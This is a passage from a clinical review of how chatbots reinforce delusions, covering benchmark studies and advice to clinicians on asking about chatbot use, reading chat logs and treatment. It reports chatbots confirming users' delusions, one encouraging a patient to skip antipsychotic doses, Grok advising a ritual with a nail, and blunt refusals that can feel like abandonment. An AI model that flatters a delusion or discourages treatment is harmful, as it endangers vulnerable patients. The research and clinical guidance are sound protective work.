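All three versions did much worse with the psychotic messages. Grandiose and disorganised messages drew inappropriate replies more often than other delusional ones, though this finding was exploratory. Gratzer, who writes a psychiatric newsletter, reproduces an example in which a user said that a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity. ChatGPT called this "incredible" and gave the user a list of priorities.

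These results are already dated. GPT-5 Auto was the default for paying users until November 2025, and OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in March 2026.

### What "26 times" means

The figure in the headlines was 26, as in Dolan's (2026) *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. It refers only to the free version but comes from an analysis of all three versions together, whereas the 43 in the table comes from the free version's replies alone. Both are estimates of the same thing, and their margins of error overlap widely.

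The exact figure, 25.84, is a cumulative odds ratio. It is "cumulative" because there were three possible ratings, and the analysis assumes that a psychotic message multiplies the odds of a worse rating by the same amount wherever the line is drawn between better and worse. As with the chat-log figures on romantic messages, the probability rises by a smaller multiple than the odds. For example, if one in ten control replies were less than completely appropriate (an invented number), the probability after a psychotic message would be 74%, roughly seven times as high. The two multiples are closer when bad replies are rarer among the controls. The preprint's abstract does not distinguish the two when it describes psychotic messages as "25.84 times more likely" to elicit inappropriate replies.

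The ratio also depends on how easy the controls were. Almost any sympathetic reply is appropriate for a woman who suspects an affair. A good reply to the woman who believes her husband has been cloned has to recognise the psychosis, avoid reinforcing it, acknowledge the urgency and offer resources, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). A single rating can't separate a reply that endorsed the delusion from one that left the belief alone but failed to suggest a doctor. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT often responded badly, but not how often it was complicit.

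The gap between the free and paid versions may matter more to clinicians than the headline number. In the joint analysis, the paid version, GPT-5 Auto, had an odds ratio of 8.53, about a third of the free version's. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that this gap was the only meaningful difference they found between versions. People at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, so they may be more likely to use the free version.

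### The same distress, with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues made a closer comparison by creating two versions of each simulated user, one with a delusion and one without. The delusions included beliefs in a spiritual mission and a conscious AI. Over 16 turns, both versions went through the same stages of distress, from the same casual chat at the start to mentions of self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else in the last four turns. Differences in the chatbot's replies could therefore be attributed to the delusion, though only approximately, because each conversation also developed in its own way.

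The six chatbots fell into two groups. When the user was deluded, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion at least partly in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) in 53% to 61%. The last four are open-weight models, which anyone can download and build into a product.

The researchers also counted safety interventions, meaning replies that directed the user towards professional or other support. In the final, most dangerous stage, OLMo intervened in 37.2% of replies when the user was not deluded and 8.3% when the user was. It intervened at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. Qwen's figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead intervened more when the user was deluded.

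The failing models could detect the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, all six models rated it as at least moderate in the great majority of the last four turns, with or without a delusion. But the rating did not lead to a safe reply. A user who said that self-harm had a spiritual purpose could receive a reply about its meaning, while the same disclosure without that purpose prompted advice to get help.

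This also refines the earlier finding that accepting the user's premises did more damage than warmth. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with equally fewer interventions whether or not the user was deluded, while runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions only when the user was deluded.

These conversations were all between language models and were far shorter than those in many case reports. None of the simulated users had a persecutory delusion, so the results may not apply to someone who is afraid of his neighbours.

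### Why one message is not enough

A single-message test leaves out the chatbot's own earlier replies, which were the strongest influence on its later ones in Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real chat logs. Jutla acknowledges that his team may therefore have underestimated the problem.

Two early tests used conversations instead. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which ran eight models through 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each. The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns where one was applicable. Spiral-Bench, created by Sam Paech, has one model play a suggestible user for 20 turns. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that GPT-5 did best, with 87 points, and DeepSeek's R1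 did worst, with 22.4. GPT-5 also did the grading, which is a reason to treat its own score with caution. Both sets of scores are from 2025 and mostly describe models that their makers have since replaced.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, measured how a long conversation affects a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation with an earlier ChatGPT model. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence. In December 2025, the researchers gave this conversation to five other models as if it were their own, then sent a test message, for example about stopping medication or cutting off family. They also sent the same messages after only the first 50 turns, and with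 no history. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each reply scored the replies for risk and safety, from 0 to 3.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-4o (retired) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
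| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |

GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history and 2.12 with the full history, so a test that used only first messages would have missed most of the danger. Grok co-constructed a false belief in a single reply, with no history. When a user wrote that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

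The two safest models expressed more concern and challenged the belief more often when given the long history. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one fictional patient and, in nearly every case, one reply per test message.

Moore and colleagues got a less comforting result in DelusionEval, which replayed real chat logs to newer models. GPT-5.4 showed a group of four delusion-related behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% for the chatbots in the original logs. The 86.2% is an unfair baseline, because the researchers chose passages where the chatbots had replied badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, the figure was 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a better estimate of the improvement, and it is still large.

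Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, scored 32.3%. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic and other relationship-building replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%).

Moore and colleagues then put more of the original conversation in front of the test passages. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. It also produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often. The researchers estimate that every 100 extra messages added about four percentage points to the rate of delusional replies, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

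It is unclear why a longer history made GPT-5.2 safer in one study and GPT-5.4 less safe in the other. Lee's conversation escalates towards an obvious delusion and the test messages are blunt, which may make the problem easier for a well-trained model to detect. Real conversations wander, and the dangerous message may be ambiguous. The two studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

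The University of Oxford reports that, in simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. Newer models also did better in these simulations, although concerning replies were still widespread.

### The app and the model behind it

Most of these tests reached the models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model without going through the app. Patients use the app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference matters. Research assistants copied messages from a simulated user into ChatGPT by hand, in 20-turn conversations, and compared the replies with those from the API.

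GPT-4o, which is no longer current, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse than the API. Testing through the API can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, although OpenAI still offered it under the same name.

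This makes companies' safety claims hard to check. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues found no statistically meaningful difference between them, while Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the app. These findings can both be right, because Shen and colleagues' margins of error were so wide that they could have missed a real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues also counted flattery and escalation over a whole conversation, where GPT-5 had more room to do better, but still found that it was sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

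OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' performance can degrade in long conversations, according to Jutla. Anthropic has described testing its models by having them continue an existing conversation, much as Nicholls and colleagues did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a system card describing a later model's safety measures and test results, calls the overall approach to safety similar to that for earlier models in the series. A clinician can't predict from such a general statement what the app will write to a particular patient after 300 messages. Outside tests help, though they are not always fully independent. OpenAI and Google both supported the work on DelusionEval, for example.

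### Lectures and refusals

A chatbot that never endorses a delusion can still treat the patient badly. Suppose a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with the man who thinks his neighbours are signalling, and an update then makes it reply, "I can't discuss this. These are symptoms of psychosis. Please contact a professional." The reply passes all five tests of co-construction, but it flatly contradicts him and ends the conversation while he is alone and frightened. Patients sometimes defended their beliefs when psychiatrists contradicted them. He could do the same, or he could open a more agreeable chatbot.

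The tests show signs of this. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of the user's emotions, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters agreed poorly about dismissiveness, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Paech nicknamed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B "the cold shower" for its blunt replies in Spiral-Bench.

In DelusionEval, an automated classifier counted 5.4% of all replies as refusals. The share rose to 13.6% in passages chosen because the original chatbot had validated the feelings behind a user's thoughts of self-harm. Some of these refusals may have been kind and included a helpline number, but a refusal at that moment may still feel like abandonment.

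Safeguards can also wrongly flag people who have no delusion. Aquilina and colleagues found that the weaker models confirmed fewer delusions when they first had to judge whether the user was deluded and then received guidance on how to reply. However, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled 62% of the messages from merely distressed users as delusional, so a grieving woman could be treated as psychotic. OLMo made the opposite mistake and missed 80% of the delusional messages.

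The safer models in Nicholls and colleagues' study often did better by taking responsibility for having gone along with Lee's belief, so that the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. They also used the existing relationship to steer him towards help. For the man at the window, the reply might be, "I agreed too quickly that the lights were signals, and I can't know that. You sound exhausted. Who could you ring tonight?" No patient took part in any of these tests, so nobody knows whether a real person in his position would accept this more readily than a lecture.

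### What a patient means by "ChatGPT"

When a patient mentions using ChatGPT, the clinician still knows very little about how it is likely to reply. The free and paid versions may differ, and a log from early 2025 may come from a model that no longer exists. Companies have also released newer models than those tested here. Standing instructions, such as a request to stay in character, can also affect the replies, and a patient and clinician could change some of these settings together.

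The biggest gap in the evidence is memory across conversations. Shen and colleagues used a new session for every message, Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and the chatbots in DelusionEval had no memory of other conversations. None of these studies tested what happens when someone has confided in a chatbot on one account for a year and it retrieves those confidences in each new chat.

For the same reason, a doctor can't find out what a chatbot told a patient by typing the patient's question into her own phone. With no earlier conversation, GPT-4o answered a question about its consciousness with "I don't experience emotions or consciousness." After Lee's 116 turns, it answered the same question by calling itself "an emergent mind". A doctor who asked on her own phone would probably have seen only the first answer.

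## How can a clinician detect it?

A doctor who can't reproduce a patient's chatbot conversation on her own phone has to ask him about it and, if he agrees, read it. These steps are easy to miss. The staff who admitted the Danish student neither asked about his conversations nor read them, although he had mentioned ChatGPT.

### Starting the conversation

*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026), a two-page article in *JAMA Psychiatry*, recommends ways to talk to patients about their use of AI. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) quotes its central claim, that these conversations are essential and clinicians already have the skills for them.

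Shaddy Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, would start by presenting chatbot use as ordinary. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) gives his suggested opening. The clinician says that AI is growing quickly and that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asks, "Is that the case for you?" If the patient says yes, the clinician asks what was helpful and whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends asking about the benefits first. It also suggests inviting patients to bring in their prompts and the chatbot's replies, and returning to the subject at later visits.

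Saba's reason for avoiding judgement is that patients who feel judged won't want to work with the clinician. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told NPR that people often tell chatbots things they tell no one else for fear of being judged. These may include suicidal thoughts. But *The Parallel Consultation* describes an interviewee who began to censor what they wrote after running into a chatbot's safety measures. A doctor who looks alarmed could make patients hold back in the same way.

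Asking what the chatbot wrote also lets the clinician explore a belief without agreeing or arguing. The psychiatrists recorded in Rome could ask patients what they believed without starting a dispute, and asking what the chatbot wrote should be no harder.

Besides being friendly, a clinician needs to ask in detail about the patient's chatbot use. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous reports that his team sent a short case description to more than 100 mental health clinicians. In the case, a man with OCD and anxiety has stopped going to a support group that had helped him. He now spends several hours a night with a chatbot and says, "It understands me better than anyone." Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many didn't explore how much he used the chatbot or in what pattern. Torous doesn't say how many left this out, and clinicians may ask more in a real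 appointment than they write in response to a case description. He recommends asking how much and when the patient uses the chatbot, what they discuss, what the patient gets from it, what it replaces and which chatbot it is.

Other guidance from 2026 largely agrees. HMP Global Learning Network's conference report advises clinicians to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about social media or drugs. The American Psychological Association (APA) published a guide to safer use for patients in June, which includes checking a chatbot's advice against other sources. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) advises clinicians to watch for dependency and for distorted thinking that the chatbot has reinforced. All this is expert opinion. As *The Parallel Consultation* acknowledges, nobody has shown that asking about chatbots improves patients' outcomes.

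### How many patients don't tell anyone?

Surveys suggest that most people who use chatbots for their mental health don't tell a professional. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 276 such users from the Belgian public. Of the 111 in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist. Of those who had been in treatment in the past, 88.4% had not, but many of them may have finished therapy before they started using chatbots this way, since only about one in ten of the 276 had done so for more than a year. The participants had volunteered through social media, press articles and lectures, so they may not be typical.

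McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, used a nationally representative panel of people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were no more likely to have told anyone, but this comparison included fewer than 200 users, and its margin of error was wide enough to hide a large difference either way.

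Patients who don't tell a doctor about their AI use aren't necessarily hiding it. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, 82.5% of people who had used AI before a medical visit said they had not informed a physician. The researchers warn against treating this as a rate of concealment, because they didn't confirm that these people had gone on to see a physician. Many may also have had no reason to think a doctor would be interested. Of all respondents, 71.8% thought doctors should ask about AI use.

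These figures can be consistent with APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, in which more than three-quarters of psychologists report that patients discuss AI in therapy, because a psychologist is counted if even one patient does so. If 20 of her patients use chatbots and two mention it, she is among the three-quarters, even though 90% of those patients have not told her.

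None of these surveys focused on people with delusions. Someone who believes he is under surveillance, or whose chatbot has advised secrecy, may be even less likely to volunteer the information.

### Six questions about a belief

Once a patient says he has discussed a worrying belief with a chatbot, the clinician can ask about that belief specifically. The wording of the questions below is invented for the man who thinks his neighbours are signalling, and nobody has validated the questions as a set.

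| What to find out | Possible wording | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What he uses, and when | "Which chatbot is it? What time do you usually talk to it, and for how long?" | The reply depends on the product, and long nights may mean mania or lost sleep. |
| What he asked about this belief | "What did you type when you first asked about the lights?" | His question may have contained the belief already. |
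| What it answered | "What did it say? Was any of it new to you?" | The chatbot may have added to the belief. |
| How certain he was before and after | "From 0 to 100, how sure were you before you asked? And after? And today?" | His conviction may have changed even if the belief hasn't. |
| Who else he has told | "Who else knows about this? What do they think?" | Other people may still be able to help him test the belief. |
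| What he did on its advice | "Have you done anything, or stopped anything, because of what it said?" | He may have stopped his tablets or planned to confront someone. |

The second question matters because, as *The Parallel Consultation* puts it, "the prompt frequently contains the diagnosis". If he asked why lights across a street might flicker and the reply was about signals, the chatbot introduced that idea, whereas he supplied it himself if he asked what it means when neighbours signal with their lights.

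The question about certainty is the least reliable because it depends on memory. A patient who is sure today may think he was always sure. A rating of how sure he is today is more useful, particularly if the clinician asks for it at each visit and compares the ratings with how much he used the chatbot between visits.

Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask how human the chatbot seems to the patient, how much he trusts it, and whether he uses it most when he is sleepless, intoxicated or under acute stress. If he consents, his partner or sister may be able to answer some of these questions, since relatives often notice a loss of insight that the patient can't.

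### Reading the log together

Some patients are glad to share their conversations. A psychiatrist told HCPLive (2026) that patients give her printouts, which she usually reads and discusses with them. Some have told her that ChatGPT had known them for two years and didn't think they had schizophrenia. The chat log would let patient and doctor check what ChatGPT based this on, including whether the patient had ever mentioned hearing voices.

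The clinician should first check the latest messages in the log for suicidal thoughts, plans to hurt somebody or stopped medication, because a threat to anyone's life can't wait for a careful reading. She and the patient can then work through the rest in order. Nobody has tested the following procedure, but it makes the five tests of co-construction easier to apply.

1. **Find where the belief first appears, and who wrote it.** Searching for a word such as "neighbour" finds the obvious place, but the messages just before it may contain an earlier hint.
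2. **List each new element of the belief and its author.** If the chatbot wrote it, note whether the patient had asked for it.
3. **Look at what followed each doubt.** Doubts often take the form of a question ("Am I imagining this?") or a report of what somebody else thinks. The reply may help the patient to test the belief, ignore the doubt or explain it away.
4. **Look for advice about treatment and other people.** The names of his tablets, his doctor and his relatives are good search terms.
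5. **Apply the five tests to the whole sequence, not just to single replies.**

For the man at the window, the second step might produce the following list.

| Element of the belief | Who wrote it first | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours are signalling about him. | Patient | He wrote that he couldn't sleep. |
| The flashes come in groups. | Chatbot | He had mentioned only lights going on and off. |
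| Two short flashes mean that he is at home. | Chatbot | He asked what the groups could mean. |
| The neighbours were practising while he was away. | Chatbot | He remembered that the lights had flickered then too. |
| His sister isn't ready for the truth. | Chatbot | He wrote that she blamed the wiring. |
| The whole street is involved. | Patient | He had just come back from a walk. |

The chatbot wrote four of the six elements, but what those elements did is more informative than their number. Two of them explained away a reason to doubt. These are more serious than the code, which was partly his because he had asked for a meaning. The last element came from him alone, which suggests that he was also extending the belief without help and might continue if he stopped using the chatbot.

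The clinician then needs to compare the list with his medical history. If his sister remembers him talking about the lights a month before his first message, the chatbot didn't start the belief, though it may still have strengthened it. The clinician can also use the dates and times in the log to check whether his long nights came before or after the belief took hold.

Few clinicians have time to read a log of several thousand messages. Searching for key words and reading the surrounding pages is a reasonable compromise. A language model could pick out passages, but the one Moore and colleagues used wrongly flagged many, so a person would still have to check its selections.

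### What a log can hide

An accurate log may still mislead, because the patient may have had other conversations or used another product. In Bernaerts and colleagues' general sample, 86.6% used ChatGPT, 18.8% used Gemini and 14.8% used Copilot, so some people must have used more than one. The log of the man who took mushrooms began only after he had taken the drugs, so it couldn't show what he and ChatGPT had discussed before.

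The patient's standing instructions to the chatbot may not appear in the conversation. If he has told it to play a prophet and never break character, its replies will look more spontaneous than they were. Memory causes a similar problem, because a chatbot that seems to guess a patient's secret fear may have retrieved it from a chat six months earlier. The clinician can ask the patient to open the settings and show the instructions and saved memories.

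Patients also choose what to share. They may leave out a conversation because it is embarrassing or because they fear it could put them in hospital. Screenshots of only the chatbot's most striking replies can make it look worse than it was, while leaving late-night messages out of a log can make the patient look better. The clinician can ask what came just before and after an excerpt without suggesting that the patient is lying.

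The hardest thing to learn from a chat log is how the patient interpreted the replies. *The Parallel Consultation* summarises the case of a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on paliperidone, an antipsychotic. He asked ChatGPT for routine advice about home safety and gradually came to read its generic answers as warnings meant for him. He stopped his medication, checked things more and more, and relapsed. On this description, the chatbot would probably pass all five tests. A doctor who read only the log might conclude that it had done no harm, so she would also need to ask him what he thought the replies meant.

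### Privacy and the medical record

A chat log may contain more private information than a patient has told his doctor, and some of it is about other people. Before he agrees to share it, he should know which parts the clinician wants to read, what she will copy into his record, who can see the record and which disclosures she would have to act on. If he thinks refusing will count against him, his consent isn't fully voluntary. If the clinician reads the relevant part on the patient's phone, with him in the room, the clinic doesn't need to keep a copy.

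Patients may not realise that others can already see what they wrote. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that the company providing a public chatbot can view everything users submit, and Michigan Public reports that many companies use conversations to train their models. For the same reason, a clinician should not paste a patient's log into a public chatbot to summarise it.

HMP Global Learning Network's report recommends recording the patient's exposure to AI, how his symptoms changed, the themes of the conversations and what the clinician did. The next doctor can learn much more from these details than from the label "AI psychosis". A note for the man at the window might read: "Uses ChatGPT most nights, 1 to 4 a.m., since March. Raised neighbours' lights himself. Chatbot supplied the code and dismissed sister's doubts. 90% certain today. Has filmed windows, no plan to confront. Taking medication."

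Notes like this would also help researchers such as Bergson and colleagues, who depend on what clinicians write down. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends giving AI use its own searchable entry in the record.

### Is there a validated screening test?

No screening tool has been shown to detect whether a chatbot is reinforcing a patient's false belief. *The Parallel Consultation*, published in August 2026, found no validated questions even for asking patients whether they had used AI before seeking care, what it recommended or how this affected them.

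Several questionnaires measure something related:

- The PQ-B asks about 21 experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they are. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* used it alongside questions about AI that its own team had written. A high score suggests that someone needs a proper psychiatric assessment, but doesn't show whether a chatbot is involved.
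- The Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items on matters such as excessive trust and compulsive use. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* explains that it has no clinical cut-off, so no score counts as a positive result.
- The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six items on a user's bond with a piece of software. In Bernaerts and colleagues' survey, people with higher scores used chatbots somewhat more often, but a strong bond can be harmless.
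- Katsiroumpa, Konstantakopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale*, validated a measure of people's attitudes to mental health chatbots. It is not a test for illness.

A person could depend on a chatbot and be attached to it without holding any false belief. The man who misread advice about home safety might have scored low on both dependence and attachment.

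Chat logs may eventually provide a better method. UCSF describes a planned project with Stanford University to compare the logs of patients with mental illness with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The Stanford logs discussed earlier had no such records. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF researchers, hopes to find markers that could identify or predict a mental health crisis. Companies might then use them to restrict someone's access or, for children, to alert parents. But a marker of crisis would not necessarily indicate complicity, because a patient can be in crisis while the chatbot responds well.

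### Why a good test could still be wrong most of the time

Suppose somebody does develop a questionnaire that detects 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are invented. As with OpenAI's automated detection, false alarms matter more when the problem is rare.

The table compares two groups. In the first, the frequency is 0.013% of everyone in mental health care, as found in the Vanderbilt records. In the second, it is 10%, an invented figure that might apply to patients with new psychosis who talk to a chatbot every night.

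| | Everyone in mental health care | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 130 | 100 |
| True cases that test positive | 117 | 90 |
| Other patients who test positive | about 49,990 | 45 |
| Share of positives that are true cases | 0.2% | 67% |

In the first group, more than 400 patients would get a false alarm for every case found. Even if the real frequency were ten times the Vanderbilt figure, only about 2% of positive results would be correct.

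In the second group, two-thirds of the positives are true, which is enough to justify spending half an hour on a log. It isn't known whether 10% is realistic. The raters linked the psychosis to the chatbot in 28 (62%) of the 45 Vanderbilt patients who had psychosis and recorded chatbot use. That share is almost certainly too high, since doctors are more likely to write down use that worries them. The test would miss ten of the 100 true cases, so a negative result shouldn't end the inquiry when the patient's family is worried.

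### Whom to ask, and whom to ask more

The base-rate problem is a reason not to give everyone a questionnaire and act on the score, but clinicians can still reasonably ask everyone in mental health care Saba's opening question. It doesn't classify anyone as ill, and a "yes" leads only to another question. Psychiatric Times' *Clinician Competence in the Age of Chatbots* suggests adding questions about AI to existing intake forms. But *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* notes that patients also use chatbots between sessions, so asking only at the first appointment will miss people who start later.

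Family doctors could ask about chatbot use when patients come in with anxiety, low mood or poor sleep, or with a diagnosis already in mind. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care, that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy.

Clinicians should ask a smaller group of patients all six questions and, if the patients agree, look at their chat logs. This group includes chatbot users with new or returning psychosis or mania, and those whose belief has become firmer or more elaborate during heavy use. It also includes people who give up sleep, friends or a helpful group for the chatbot, or who repeatedly ask it for the same reassurance. None of these signs proves that the chatbot is responsible, but each makes the log more likely to be useful.

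How a patient acts on a chatbot's answers often matters more than how much he uses it. A clinician doesn't need to read the chat log of a patient who looked up the side effects of his tablets and kept taking them. If he stopped taking them after looking them up, the clinician should ask what the chatbot told him.

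## How can a clinician interrupt it?

When a chatbot persuades a patient to skip his tablets, his doctors may wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe how one team avoided this mistake with the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah. He had joined a programme for first-episode psychosis after becoming withdrawn and behaving oddly. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. His doctors prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. His parents reported that he was increasingly secretive, and he now spent most evenings alone with the chatbot.

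A peer-support worker won the patient's trust and learned what he and Noah had been talking about. When the patient raised concerns about paliperidone, Noah agreed that chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug may have done little because he wasn't taking enough of it.

The team switched him, with his and his parents' agreement, to a long-acting injection of the same drug, which he needed only once a month after two starting doses. They presented it as a way to avoid deciding about medication every day. They told him they were concerned that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't debate whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic programs, not sentient clinicians. He and the team also wrote a safety plan under which he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use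 the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person social anxiety group.

Over about three months his conviction weakened. He went to more groups, used the chatbot less and began to complain that it had misled him about his medication. His stability closely followed how reliably he accepted the injections, which suggests that the drug accounted for much of the improvement. But the team changed everything at about the same time, so the case can't show what the safety plan contributed.

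### What have trials tested?

No trial appears to have tested a treatment aimed at a chatbot's part in a delusion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots with simulated users. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they had to extrapolate from general principles.

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they interfere with the patient's use of a chatbot.

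| Step | Best support so far | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the illness and restoring sleep | Trials of medication and therapy for psychosis in general; single cases for sleep | Side effects, or the patient refuses |
| Offering another explanation | Trials of cognitive therapy as a whole; single cases for teaching patients about chatbots | The patient feels dismissed |
| Reading the log to invite doubt | Expert opinion | The log persuades him again |
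| Asking another chatbot | One patient's remark | It agrees with him |
| Changing memory and instructions | One case for memory; clinicians' impressions for instructions | He can easily reverse the change |
| Agreeing on limits | Single cases, combined with other treatment | He loses company |
| Involving family | Single cases and expert opinion | Relatives become guards |
| Writing an advance statement | Expert opinion | The chatbot ignores it |
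| Restricting access during acute illness | One case, and reports of people separated from someone who shared their delusion | Coercion and secret use |

### Treating the illness and restoring sleep

A clinician can treat psychosis or mania without determining whether the chatbot caused it. Sleep deserves particular attention because going to bed at eleven also keeps a patient from talking to the chatbot late at night, when he was most likely to do so.

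*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer in an unhappy marriage who had been using a chatbot for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wished her husband would say that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. Her treatment combined an antipsychotic, psychotherapy, more sleep, less chatbot use and an explanation of how AI works. Her symptoms gradually went away over the following weeks, but some of the marital problems, which had been one of her main reasons for turning to the chatbot, remained.

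Talking therapy could address such reasons, but only a minority of people can get cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, according to a TrialX listing for a study of SloMo. SloMo combines therapy sessions with an app to help people notice when they are jumping to a frightening conclusion and slow down. Researchers had already tested it in a randomised trial of 361 people using mental health services. Slowing down might help someone used to getting an answer within seconds, but SloMo is a treatment for fearful thinking in general, not for chatbot use.

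### Offering another explanation

A patient may keep returning to a chatbot because it gives him an explanation of what is happening to him. If the clinician only tells him to stop, he loses that explanation and has nothing to replace it. The clinician and patient can work out another explanation together, as in cognitive therapy. It should also account for the chatbot's replies, which felt like understanding but may have come more from sycophancy.

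*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recommends teaching patients about sycophancy and the feedback loop it can create. With the man who thinks his neighbours are signalling, asking a question may work better than lecturing him: "What do you think the chatbot would have said if you had told it the wiring was faulty?" He may realise that it would probably have agreed with that too.

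This knowledge offers limited protection, since Ms. A became deluded despite having worked with language models. The explanation can also hurt. The 19-year-old had described Noah as the only person who understood him, so telling him it was "just a program" could have sounded like mockery. His team explored what the relationship meant to him and talked about the harm it had done, and he later came to his own conclusion about Noah.

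### Using the log to invite doubt

Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reviewing parts of the chat log with the patient to understand how the chatbot reinforced the belief. The clinician can then use a list of which ideas came from the patient and which from the chatbot as part of the treatment. The clinician might ask the patient which ideas they think they would have had on their own.

A clinician can usefully start with a passage in which the patient himself expressed doubt, as the man who took mushrooms did when he asked ChatGPT if its answers were correct. The clinician could tell him that this was a sensible question and ask who else might have been able to answer it. This gives him credit for the doubt, so he doesn't have to defend himself against it.

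Rereading the log could convince him again, especially if he is still manic or short of sleep. The clinician can ask him to rate his certainty before and after the reading, and stop if the rating rises. Before anyone deletes the chat history, as the 19-year-old's plan required, it is worth saving a copy with his permission, because it is the best record he and his doctors have of how the belief developed.

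### Asking another chatbot

A patient who trusts chatbots more than doctors may be willing to put his question to a different chatbot, or to the same one in a new conversation with its memory switched off. In his own account, published in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the man who took mushrooms says he gave the same prompt to another language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or other health professional. He wrote the account after recovering and doesn't say when he made the comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have changed his mind while he was ill.

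The patient's question to the chatbot should leave out the belief, for example "What could make the lights in a building go on and off at night?" The patient can also present the theory as somebody else's, so that a chatbot that tends to flatter him is less likely to defend it. He and the clinician should agree beforehand on what they would conclude from each possible answer.

This can still backfire, because some chatbots endorse a delusion in their first reply, which would give the patient what looks like independent confirmation. If the new chatbot disagrees, the patient can object that it lacks the full story. ChatGPT had already given that argument to the man who took mushrooms, as a reason to discount other people's opinions.

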